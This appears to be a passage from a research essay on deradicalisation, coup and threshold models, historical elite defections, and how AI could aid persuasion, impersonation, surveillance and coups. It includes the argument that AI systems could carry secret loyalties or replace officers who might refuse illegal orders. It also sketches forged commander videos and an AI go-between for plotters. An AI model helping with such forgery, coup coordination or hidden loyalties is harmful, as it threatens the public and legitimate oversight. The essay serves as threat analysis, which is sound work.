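Researchers distinguish disengagement (ceasing to take part in a violent group) from deradicalisation (giving up its beliefs). In *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier, Emma Leonard Boyle and colleagues analysed 87 autobiographies by former members of terrorist groups. The writers more often attributed their departure to disappointment with the group's strategy, leaders or daily life than to losing faith in its ideology. People who publish memoirs are unusual, and they may prefer to say that the group betrayed the cause than that they were wrong about it.

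A similar pattern appeared in Iraq after ISIS lost Mosul. Atran reports that most Sunni Arabs in camps for displaced people had initially welcomed ISIS but came to see its rule as brutal, corrupt and hypocritical. Their experience turned them against the organisation, but they still wanted Islamic law and a caliphate.

Separation from comrades may not be enough to end a commitment. In 35 Spanish prisons, researchers compared convicted jihadists with gang members and other criminals, who had served nearly five years on average. The prisons had separated both the jihadists and the gang members from their associates. The gang members reported becoming less attached to their gangs and their code of honour, but the jihadists reported no loss of attachment to their group or their religion. Intensive contact may therefore matter more for acquiring a religious commitment than for keeping it.

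### How values become sacred, and whether they can stop being so

Governments can help make a value sacred. Iran's leaders described nuclear energy as an inalienable right and compared sanctions to the persecution of the Prophet Muhammad, and people in areas with less access to Western media were more likely to treat the nuclear programme as a sacred value. Those areas were also more rural, so this does not prove that the rhetoric caused the commitment.

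Exclusion may have the same effect. In an experiment by Clara Pretus, Nafees Hamid and colleagues (2018), young men of Moroccan origin in Spain played a virtual ball game in which the other players ignored some of them. The excluded men became more willing to fight for values they had not previously held sacred, and their brain activity when considering those values became more like their activity when considering sacred ones. Bombing, sanctions and insults from a foreign power could plausibly make people feel excluded too, which would make it harder for that power's propagandists to persuade them.

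There is less evidence on how a value stops being sacred. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) studied men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. The men said they were less willing to fight and die for a value after learning that their peers were less willing, and they did not have to abandon the value to make this change. An AI network posing as fellow believers might try to exploit this, but the experiment involved only 30 men and measured what they said, not what they did.

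Research on far-right partisans found that they shared misinformation about sacred values despite fact-checks. Atran concludes from this that evidence and logical argument are largely irrelevant to changing true believers' minds. AI's success with conspiracy beliefs is a reason to doubt that this is true in general. But evidence can contradict the claims in a conspiracy theory, whereas there is little to fact-check in "God gave us this land" or "we must govern ourselves". Hackenburg, Costello and their colleagues did not test AI against commitments of that kind.

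### What a skilled persuader could try

A persuader could set one cherished value against another. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that a message about a concrete future threat to Israeli democracy could change non-religious Israelis' attitudes towards the conflict with the Palestinians. The message would presumably have less effect on someone who valued the land above democracy. An AI that had talked with someone for years might be good at discovering which values that person would put first.

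Symbolic concessions are another possibility. Atran and Axelrod interviewed Israeli and Palestinian leaders and surveyed the public. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, they argue that reframing a dispute can help overcome barriers to a settlement. When they raised American aid with Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, he replied angrily, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology for the events of 1948 was important as a beginning, but that something also had to be done about the lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu wanted proof, including changes to textbooks, that any Palestinian recognition of Israel was sincere.

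These replies suggest only a limited opening for persuasion. Eloquence could help find and word the right apology, but only Israel's government could make it, and the government would have to defend it before its own public. Researchers told participants that the other side would make the concession, so the experiments did not test whether a suspicious enemy would believe such a promise. A false apology might work briefly, but if discovered, it would probably cause more anger than an offer of money. A genuine concession helps end a conflict by compromise, which is of little use to an attacker who wants the other side to give up everything.

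It is easier for a ruler to attach his aims to what his people already hold sacred. After Germany invaded in 1941, Stalin appealed to love of the motherland more than to communism and halted his campaign against the Orthodox Church. Russians already valued their country, so he only had to persuade them that fighting under his command was the way to defend it.

Devotion to a value can also turn a believer against his own side. One ISIS fighter told researchers that he would stop trusting his fellow fighters if they compromised on Islamic law. Such a man would be hard to talk out of his faith, but an enemy might be able to convince him that his leaders had betrayed it.

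## Models of how a coalition holds or breaks

Most of the officers and officials who keep a ruler in power stay loyal partly because they expect their colleagues to stay loyal, and many would leave if they expected their colleagues to leave. This is the best reason to think targeting a few people might work where mass persuasion fails. If enough others are ready to follow, the persuader only has to persuade the people who would leave first.

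### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

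Suppose someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

A persuader might find this encouraging. In the second crowd, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would increase the number of rioters from one to 100. Cutting the thresholds of the fifty most cautious people to 10 would add no rioters, because still nobody would be willing to join the first one.

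But it is also hard to predict which way a message will push a crowd. Suppose a campaign against a government lowers almost everyone's threshold to 1, but makes the one person who would have started a riot slightly more careful, so that he too waits for someone else to start. Then nobody riots, even though almost everyone has become much more willing to.

To avoid such mistakes, a persuader would need to know individual thresholds, which people may not know themselves. Knowing how thresholds are distributed across the population is not enough. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 gather at random from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, about half will produce one rioter or none. Friendships matter too. When he gave friends more influence than strangers, the riot of 100 usually shrank to a single person.

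These results assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who occasionally act too early or too late, in groups close to a tipping point, with an average threshold of 25. Without randomness, about a quarter of the groups of 100 rioted almost completely and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them eventually rioted, because somebody filled the gap by accident. Groups of ten remained very unpredictable. A mass uprising may therefore depend less on any one person than Granovetter's example suggests. In a junta of ten generals, one person can matter a great deal, but a persuader would find it hard to predict the result of winning him over.

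### Revolutions that surprise everyone

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) uses similar reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. Each person who hides their dislike of a government (preference falsification) has a point at which they would speak out, but nobody can see anyone else's. A government can therefore look unshakeable when a small shock would bring it down. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, had privately doubted that the Shah could be overthrown. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution.

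In Kuran's model, turning private opinion against a government can make a revolution possible but cannot start one, because even people who hate the government may not want to go first. A change in what people expect others to do can start one, but only if conditions are already right. In one of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government at first. The opposition grows to include everyone if people expect more than 20 per cent to join it, weighted by influence, but shrinks to nothing if they expect 19 per cent. In another example, with less discontent and weaker rewards for joining the opposition, no expectation, however exaggerated, could start a revolution.

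An AI that turned millions of people against their government might therefore seem for years to have failed, and whoever controlled it would be as surprised as everyone else if the government fell. The theory is also hard to test, because researchers can seldom measure these hidden tipping points beforehand and so can use it to explain almost any revolution, or the lack of one, after the fact.

### Coups and the appearance of victory

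In a coup, far fewer people have to choose a side, and they may have only hours to do it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). According to a review by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and keep their soldiers out of a hopeless fight.

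Plotters therefore do best to announce that they have already won and that the whole army supports them. In another review, *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) explains that Singh calls this "making a fact". If officers believe the announcement, they stop resisting, and it becomes true. This gives a persuader an unusual opportunity, because the limit on how far anyone can sway a rational listener assumes fixed facts, and here the listeners' beliefs can change the facts.

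The message has to be public, though. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that officers must believe both that the coup will succeed and that everyone else thinks so. A television broadcast can convince them of both because viewers know that others are watching, whereas an officer who reads a private message doesn't know who else has received it. AI has done best in private conversation, which suits this task poorly. If it separately persuaded ten generals that the president should go, each might still think he was the only one.

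An AI could try to solve this by acting as a go-between. It could ask each general whether he would move if six others did, and reveal the answers only when seven had agreed. But the generals would have to trust that the AI was not working for the president.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, model the decision to join as a comparison of gains and losses. Let b be the benefit of joining a coup that succeeds, k the cost of joining one that fails, and P the person's estimate of the chance of success. If staying out brings neither gain nor loss, he should join when

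P × b > (1 − P) × k, which means P > k / (b + k).

An officer who would gain 1 from joining a successful coup and lose 9 from joining a failed one should join only if he is more than 90 per cent sure of success. If an AI made him want the change of government twice as much, he would still have to be 82 per cent sure. If instead he would lose 8 because victorious plotters punished anyone who had stayed loyal, he would have to be only just over 50 per cent sure, so in this example the threat lowers the confidence he needs far more than the persuasion does.

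Baker and colleagues also compared the outcomes of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, counting each year in which a country had a coup attempt. Of the 82 with wide popular participation, 71 succeeded. None of the 198 classed as conspiracies succeeded, but many of those were probably plots that the government discovered before they began. Among the remaining 559, the success rate was 55 per cent. Wide participation is therefore associated with success, though people also prefer to join coups that they expect to win.

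### Whether private opinions still matter

Singh's critics think he overstates how much plotters' messages matter. In 2016 Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster and still failed. Singh replied, in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that they had used it badly by having a newsreader read out an anonymous statement. When a general shows his face, he risks his life, so viewers infer that he expects to win. President Erdoğan also reached the public through a channel that the plotters had failed to shut down. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* suggests that plotters may be able to send a convincing message only if soldiers or the public already regard the government as illegitimate. Sutton notes that coups by senior officers may succeed more often because those officers command more force, not because other officers find them more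 credible.

Orbach gives two examples from before Singh's period in which political beliefs shaped what officers expected of one another. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, undecided officers could not side with the rebels once the Emperor had condemned them. Legitimacy can therefore protect a ruler even from officers who don't believe in it, because they expect their colleagues and soldiers to act on it.

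Public opinion can also influence a coup when people express it in visible protests. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models protests as a public signal that helps members of the elite coordinate, and finds that the elite overreact to the signal because everyone can see it. In a related model, Tyson and Smith (2016) point out that a regime's supporters have to coordinate too, which makes public information matter even more. A mass campaign that persuaded only enough people to fill one square with protesters might therefore do more to bring down a ruler than one that changed many minds in private.

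### Why a ruler's supporters stay

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in a 2003 book, holds that supporters stay loyal to a ruler because of what they would lose by changing sides. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A challenger may need some of the ruler's supporters to win, but can replace them afterwards with anyone else in the selectorate.

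Suppose a ruler pays each member of his coalition 10 a year. A challenger offers one of them 60 in the first year, after which the member's chance of keeping a place, at the same 10 a year, is the coalition's share of the selectorate. Over ten years, loyalty is worth 100. If the coalition has 1,000 members in a selectorate of 100,000, that chance is 1 per cent and defection is worth 60 plus 0.9, or 60.9, so the offer fails. If the coalition has 50,000 members, the chance is 50 per cent and defection is worth 60 plus 45, or 105, so the offer succeeds. *Coups: Different Mechanisms and Their Consequences for Institution Change* (2025) extends the theory and predicts that coups are most likely when the coalition is near the size at which its members gain least from belonging.

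The political scientist Milan Svolik, who studies power-sharing in dictatorships, argues that supporters also have reason to fear the ruler. He found that about two-thirds of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War fell to coups. In his account, a ruler is always tempted to take power from his allies, whose main defence is the threat to overthrow him. They can't see everything he is planning, so they have to act on suspicion. If he survives long enough, he may become too strong for them to threaten.

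Suspicion between a ruler and their generals gives a persuader an opening to start a conflict that neither side had planned. Forged evidence of a coming purge might lead the generals to strike first, and forged evidence of a plot might lead the ruler to purge them.

Outsiders can also divide a coalition by rewarding some of its members. Timothy Crawford, who studies how states split hostile alliances, calls such efforts wedge strategies. He argues that making concessions to one member while staying firm with the others, which he calls selective accommodation, generally works better than threats, which tend to push allies together. For example, if one rebel group wants a port and its ally wants independence, the government can offer the first group the port.

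### What a defector needs besides a good argument

A rebel group offered a port must believe that the government will hand it over and not take it back once the alliance has collapsed. This credible-promise problem is worse for an individual, who may have no army to enforce the bargain. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) cites research showing that dictators purge elites after coups. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments also turn on people who helped them to power, partly because they have just seen how quickly supporters can change sides.

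If the officer in the earlier example expects the plotters to purge him after they win, he gains nothing by joining, however confident he is that they will win. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining". Plotters can make a promise more believable in ways that eloquence can't replace, such as paying the officer in advance, moving his family abroad or letting him keep command of his troops.

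An officer's invitation to join a coup may be a test sent by his own government. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police ran a fake monarchist underground, called the Trust, to catch real opponents. If half of all invitations are tests, an officer who accepts one has at most a 50 per cent chance of joining a successful coup, however good the argument. An officer who needs to be 90 per cent sure of success should refuse, and reporting the invitation would be safer still. AI makes such tests easy to produce, so a ruler could send every officer a different one each month.

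Even listening to the other side can be dangerous. Singh guessed that most Venezuelan soldiers did not follow the opposition leader Juan Guaidó on Twitter in 2019, because military intelligence would have treated following him as a sign of treason. A long conversation with a foreign chatbot would be more incriminating. An officer might speak freely to an assistant he used every day, but if his own government controlled it, he would be revealing any disloyalty to that government.

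### Cheap forgery

A persuader without a general's support could fake it with a convincing video of the army's commander declaring for the rebels. The video would have to be believed for only a few hours, and if it aired on national television, officers would know that their colleagues had seen it. If enough of them acted before the commander could deny it, he might find it safer to join the rebels. Such a forgery would be most dangerous the first time it was tried, during a crisis, when nobody could reach the commander.

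Forged messages would probably work less well with repetition, since people who know that forgeries are common discount real messages too. This distrust would mostly help rulers, since officers who don't know what to believe will tend to keep obeying. A ruler could even circulate fake calls to revolt so that people would ignore a real one. *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2007) showed in a model that a regime can improve its chances of survival by manipulating information even when its citizens are perfectly rational.

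But a ruler facing a coup also needs people to believe him. In Singh's view, King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated a coup in 1981 by condemning it on television in his military uniform. At the end of 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had been seriously ill, appeared in a New Year video that some of his opponents called a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later and failed. Nobody has shown that the video was fake. If officers stopped trusting video, they would have to rely on what they could see for themselves, such as whose troops were guarding the palace.

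## Historical cases of divide-and-rule and elite defection

Outsiders who have split an enemy's coalition have usually offered money, transport, protection or a chance to survive, as well as arguments.

### Germany and the Bolsheviks, 1917

In the spring of 1917 Germany was fighting Russia in the east and France and Britain in the west. The Tsar had fallen in March, but the Provisional Government that replaced him kept fighting, so Germany's leaders helped Russians who wanted to end the war. Zeman's *Germany and the Revolution in Russia, 1915-1918* traces the German Foreign Ministry's interest in a Russian revolution back to January 1915.

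According to DW's *Germany's role in the Russian Revolution* (2017), the Kaiser's government provided a chartered train for 32 Russian emigrants, including the Bolshevik leader Lenin, who left Zurich on 9 April. The Berliner's *A sealed train in Berlin* describes a 21 April telegram in which a German official reported that Lenin had entered Russia successfully.

Germany also gave the Bolsheviks money, though historians disagree about how much reached them and what difference it made. In December 1917 the German foreign secretary, Richard von Kühlmann, wrote that German funds had enabled the party to build its newspaper and widen its support, but he had an interest in crediting his own ministry. Senn notes in *New Documents on Lenin's Departure from Switzerland, 1917* that accounts of the journey lacked a firm documentary basis until the German archives opened in the 1950s.

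Being known as Germany's ally was dangerous. Lyandres recounts in *The Bolsheviks' "German Gold" Revisited* that during an uprising in Petrograd in July 1917, the justice minister authorised a press release alleging that the German government had sent Lenin and was paying him through Stockholm. The accusation helped turn wavering soldiers against the Bolsheviks, and Lenin went into hiding.

Lenin had opposed the war from the beginning, so Germany did not have to change his mind. He in turn addressed soldiers who were tired of fighting and peasants who wanted land. The Bolsheviks took power in November and agreed to an armistice in December, but put off signing a peace treaty until the German army resumed its advance. They then accepted much harsher terms at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918.

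### American messages to Iraqi commanders, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American officers tried to win over the people around Saddam Hussein one by one. According to Buncombe, they emailed and called senior Iraqi officers and members of the political and economic elite at their private addresses and numbers, urging them to break with Saddam. A military spokesman said the goal was "to win without ever firing a shot".

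Salon (2003) reported that one general had received an anonymous call every day for months, telling him that he could not win but would be saved if he defected. An email that Salon quoted promised to protect recipients and their families if they helped prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, and threatened "grave personal consequences" if they did not. An invasion force of about 145,000 and complete control of the air backed these messages.

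Many of the targets already had no wish to die for Saddam. *Why Was the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion So Weak?* (Hosmer, 2007) attributes the army's collapse partly to this unwillingness and to a belief that resistance was futile. But in Hosmer's full study for RAND, an American research institute, interrogated officers said that the callers' Arabic was so fluent that officials took the calls for a loyalty test by Saddam's security services and refused to cooperate. Some also stopped using the telephone, which made it harder to communicate in the last days before the war.

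The Third Infantry Division, which fought its way to Baghdad, concluded in its report on the war that American planners had underestimated the fear of reprisals. Iraqis also remembered that in 1991 the United States had encouraged an uprising and then abandoned the rebels.

On the eve of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 17 Iraqi soldiers crossed into Kuwait and surrendered. American commanders hoped that many more would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military's 'Weapon of Mass Persuasion'* (2003). Few units surrendered, and most of the army went home instead. The Al-Nida Division, considered the best in the Republican Guard, shrank from about 13,000 soldiers to fewer than 1,000 without meeting American ground forces. In a Republican Guard unit of 150 men, the first to desert was the security officer responsible for the unit's loyalty. Five or six men then left every day, and more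 once heavy bombing began. RAND's interviews suggest that bombing and the approach of American troops did more than any message to cause the desertions.

Other accounts give more credit to secret deals. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, said American agents had paid some Iraqi officers not to fight. According to The Independent, he had letters from generals saying "I now work for you". Time's *The Secret Collaborators* reports that money, deals and blackmail won over senior Republican Guard officers before the war.

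Both explanations could be true, because a general who sends his men home for money looks much like one who does so out of fear. Franks had reason to advertise the operation's success, and Iraqi officers had reason to deny taking bribes. Payments may have mattered in some places, but they are unlikely to have caused desertion on such a scale.

Dawn's *US cultivated Saddam aides before invasion* reports that after the war began, the American government heard that Iraq's defence minister, Sultan Hashem Ahmed, might cooperate. It is unclear whether he ever agreed to. He surrendered that September after talks with an American general, and an Iraqi court later sentenced him to death for his part in the mass killing of Kurds. Iraq never carried out the sentence, but he died in prison in 2020. An Iraqi official considering an American promise today would have good reason to consider his case.

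The desertions made the invasion easier but the occupation much harder. American commanders had wanted the Iraqi army to change sides, and had planned to use surrendered units to keep order and guard the borders. They had invaded with less than half of the 300,000 troops in an earlier plan. But the Iraqi soldiers had gone home, so these units weren't available. Looters stripped government buildings, and future insurgents took weapons from unguarded depots. In May the occupation authorities disbanded what was left of the army and barred full members of Saddam's party from public employment. According to RAND's study, some armed resistance was probably inevitable, but these decisions and the shortage of troops helped it grow.

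### The Sunni tribes and al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006 and 2007

Many of the insurgents came from Sunni tribes in western Iraq's Anbar province. The Middle East Forum's *Sons of Iraq* points out that Saddam had kept many of these tribes loyal with money and prestige, which they lost after the invasion. They then fought the Americans alongside al-Qaeda in Iraq, the forerunner of the Islamic State.

The tribes' alliance with al-Qaeda broke down because al-Qaeda murdered its opponents and began taking over the tribes' sources of income, as *The Anbar Awakening* (2009) explains. Sunni opinion turned against al-Qaeda from 2005, and local leaders themselves approached the Americans for protection, according to the UK government's *Iraq case study*.

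The Awakening movement began around the city of Ramadi in the autumn of 2006. The United States offered its members a ceasefire, protection and about $300 a month per fighter. By the end of 2007 it had about 100,000 members, many of them former insurgents who could identify al-Qaeda's members, safe houses and roadside bombs. At that rate their wages came to about $30 million a month, a tiny fraction of the war's cost. American military deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to about 500.

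Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro asked in *Testing the Surge* (2012) whether the tribes' change of sides would have been enough without the 30,000 American reinforcements who arrived in 2007. The best evidence comes from four earlier attempts by Sunni groups to change sides.

| Attempt | American support | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Albu Nimr tribe, 2004 | Money, weapons and a team of about a dozen special forces soldiers | Al-Qaeda killed many tribesmen and others drifted away |
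| Hamza Brigade, spring 2005 | Little help, and operations nearby that nobody coordinated with the brigade | Its enemies drove it out of its home area by September |
| Desert Protectors, autumn 2005 | Training and equipment | About a third resigned when told to serve away from home |
| Anbar People's Council, late 2005 | Places in the police, but no protection for leaders | Al-Qaeda killed almost half of the founding elders within weeks |

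These groups had much the same grievances as the later movement, and most were offered similar payments. Biddle and colleagues conclude that at least three of the four failed mainly because they could not survive al-Qaeda's counterattacks. In 2006 an American colonel in Ramadi moved his troops closer to the tribes and protected them, and the reinforcements later made this possible across much of Iraq.

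The comparison has weaknesses. Biddle and colleagues relied partly on interviews with 70 coalition officers, who may have overestimated how much the protection they provided mattered. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Anbar Awakens* describes the People's Council differently, as a group that meant to resist the Americans as well as al-Qaeda and was weakened by tribal feuds. But all the accounts agree that assassinations of its elders destroyed the council, and a more eloquent appeal would not have prevented them.

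### Negotiated surrenders in Afghanistan, 2021

In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban, the Islamist movement fighting Afghanistan's government, and promised to withdraw its troops. The Taliban then began offering deals to local officials, police and soldiers. According to *The Washington Post*, the deals started in rural villages, and Afghan officials often described them as ceasefires. Village elders typically relayed the Taliban's offer that soldiers could surrender and go home safely or stay and die. By late May 2021, *The New York Times* reported, at least 26 outposts and bases in four provinces had surrendered after such talks.

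The men who surrendered wanted above all to survive. Many had gone months without pay, and some were short of food and ammunition. The Taliban gave some of them money for the journey home and circulated videos of their release, which made its promise to spare those who surrendered more believable to the next garrison. The Taliban did not always keep that promise. In June, its fighters killed a group of commandos in the northern province of Faryab, some of them apparently while trying to surrender.

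Taliban fighters surrounded many Afghan bases, and American aircraft and maintenance crews were leaving. The US government's inspector general for Afghanistan concluded in 2022 that the decision to withdraw was the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse. As more bases fell, more senior officials began to negotiate too. On 12 August 2021, the governor of Ghazni left his city under an agreement with the Taliban, and the Afghan government arrested him on the road. Three days later the president fled and the Taliban entered Kabul, nine days after taking their first provincial capital.

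Of the four cases, this one is the strongest evidence for persuasion. Patient talks with many small groups spared the Taliban dozens of battles, and each surrender made the next more likely. But the soldiers knew the elders, and the elders' message was largely true. The soldiers could check it by looking at who surrounded them and whether any aircraft came.

### A defection that never came

Offers to an elite can fail even when its members have plenty to gain. In January 2019 Venezuela's opposition-led legislature declared its leader, Juan Guaidó, interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro and offered an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides. The United States and dozens of other governments recognised Guaidó. On 30 April, accompanied by a small group of soldiers near an air base in Caracas, he called on the rest of the armed forces to join him.

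John Bolton, the American national security adviser, said that day that the defence minister, the chief judge and the commander of the presidential guard had all agreed that Maduro must go. None of the three broke with Maduro in public, though the head of the intelligence service did and fled the country. Outsiders still don't know whether the three lost their nerve or had only pretended to agree. The American government kept saying that military action was possible, but no force was in place to protect anyone who turned against Maduro first.

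Iran in 2026 is a second example, this time despite heavy bombing. Journal21 reported that nine months after the attack that killed the supreme leader, Iran's leadership had still not split.

A list of famous successes would be misleading because it would leave out failures like these. When officers reject an approach, both sides usually have reason to keep quiet about it, and the four failed tribal attempts are known mainly because a fifth succeeded.

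### What the bargains left behind

Winning over an elite can transfer control of a country in days, but it leaves open whether the population accepts the new rulers.

The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the election of November 1917. They closed the elected assembly in January after one day and fought a civil war to stay in power. Germany gained less from the peace than it had hoped, because it had to keep hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the east to control the territory it had taken. In Ukraine it backed a coup by a conservative general, Pavlo Skoropadsky, in April 1918. His government fell in December, within weeks of Germany's defeat.

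The bargain in Anbar lasted longer and for a time seemed promising. Violence stayed low for almost four years, and in the 2010 election many Sunnis voted for a Sunni-Shia alliance that won the most seats. But the Shia prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, kept his post. His government had taken over responsibility for paying the tribal fighters, but it found permanent jobs for far fewer than it had promised and arrested some of their leaders.

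In 2014 the Islamic State captured much of Anbar. That autumn it killed hundreds of members of the Albu Nimr, the tribe that had first tried to work with the Americans ten years earlier. The broken bargain is only part of the explanation for the Islamic State's return, since the civil war in Syria and the American withdrawal in 2011 also helped it. But the same tribes had accepted patronage from Saddam, fought beside al-Qaeda and then worked for the United States, and each arrangement lasted only while the tribes got what they needed from it.

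The Afghan government that fell to the Taliban had begun with deals, since the United States had paid local commanders to help overthrow the Taliban in 2001. Fewer than a fifth of registered voters took part in its last presidential election, in 2019. When its commanders and governors made new deals with the Taliban in 2021, few people fought to save it.

The Taliban are the best counterexample to the idea that victories won through negotiated surrenders don't last, because no rival seriously threatened their control of the country in the first few years after they took power. Part of the population welcomed the end of the fighting, and some Afghans accept the Taliban's religious claim to rule. But the Taliban have held no national election, and they punish dissent severely. The United Nations mission recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces by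 June 2023, despite a general amnesty. The Taliban's survival is therefore poor evidence that Afghans consent to their rule.

Winning over an elite did not produce legitimacy by itself in any of these cases. At best, as in Iraq before 2010, a bargain gave a government a few quiet years in which it could have earned acceptance from the people who had been fighting it.

### What AI could add to each side

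An AI system could search messages, records and public posts for officials who seem discontented. But if few are ready to defect, even a good system will flag mostly loyal people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 officers would defect, and a system flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 18 potential defectors and 49 loyal officers. Anyone who approached all 67 would probably be reported quickly.

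A ruler who used the same system to look for traitors would have the same problem. If he dismissed everyone it flagged, nearly three-quarters of them would be loyal, and their colleagues would have a new reason to fear him. Better detection still probably helps rulers more than foreign recruiters, because a ruler can keep collecting evidence on his own officers and loses less by investigating a loyal one than a recruiter does by contacting one.

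AI could also keep up private conversations with hundreds of officials for months, which no intelligence service has enough skilled staff to do. This would have helped in Afghanistan, where success came from many small negotiations. It would have helped the People's Council less, because its members had already decided to change sides and needed soldiers to guard them.

Impersonation may be the most useful thing AI adds to divide-and-rule, though perhaps more for disrupting communication than for persuasion. In 2003 Americans broke into the radio network of Baghdad's air defences and announced in Arabic that one city after another had fallen. The Iraqi commander could tell from the speakers' Egyptian and Lebanese accents that they were not Iraqis, but he told a journalist that the broadcasts did the worst damage of all, because his crews could no longer talk to one another. An AI could imitate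 the right accent, or even a particular colleague.

But the telephone calls before the war failed partly because the callers sounded too much like Iraqis. Better imitation would have made the officials even more suspicious. The calls did frighten people away from their telephones. AI impersonation could spread that kind of distrust through a whole army, which would be useful to an attacker whose troops were about to cross the border but much less useful to one who hoped to avoid fighting altogether.

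Defenders can check messages with digital signatures, which show cryptographically that a message came from a particular device and that nobody has altered it. Signatures are hard to forge as long as the keys stay secret, but they do not help if the person holding the device has changed sides. A commander cut off from headquarters may also have no way to check anything.

AI monitoring could also let dictators guard against coups without weakening their armies. Saddam protected himself from coups by promoting relatives, splitting the army into rival forces with separate chains of command, and keeping regular units out of Baghdad. RAND's study finds that these measures badly weakened Iraq's defences. A ruler who could watch every officer closely might feel safe enough to appoint competent ones and let them cooperate. But Saddam's officers also lied to him about how ready their troops were,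 because they feared his reaction to bad news. Closer surveillance might make officers more guarded without making them more honest.

### Replacing people instead of persuading them

Anyone who has seized or held power has needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, police and civil servants, and their ability to refuse has limited what leaders could do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI systems and robots could do these people's work, a leader would no longer need to win most of them over.

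Suppose that an illegal order succeeds only if all 20 commanders obey, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to about 59 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but each replacement still removes a person who might have refused.

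Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. First, leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, for example by insisting that military robots obey even illegal orders from the head of state. Second, someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that goes undetected while the government or the army comes to depend on them. Third, a small group could gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, designing weapons or persuading people. They recommend that developers and governments train AI to refuse to help with coups, have independent experts check it for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions.

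The argument depends on how completely machines can replace people. Drones need fuel, repairs and spare parts, and data centres need electricity and chips, so technicians and suppliers could still refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced 100,000 soldiers might depend on a few thousand engineers, who would then have great power over him. Armies may also be slow to give machines control of weapons, and officers who understood the danger would have good reason to object.

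Persuasion could therefore matter most before the replacement is complete. A leader would have to convince generals, legislators and voters that an automated army was necessary and that its chain of command was safe. That would be much easier than convincing them to support a coup, because it resembles an ordinary policy question, and AI has changed people's minds on such questions in experiments. The leader could also plausibly cite a rival power's drones as a reason. An official who agreed might not realise that he was giving up his ability to refuse later.
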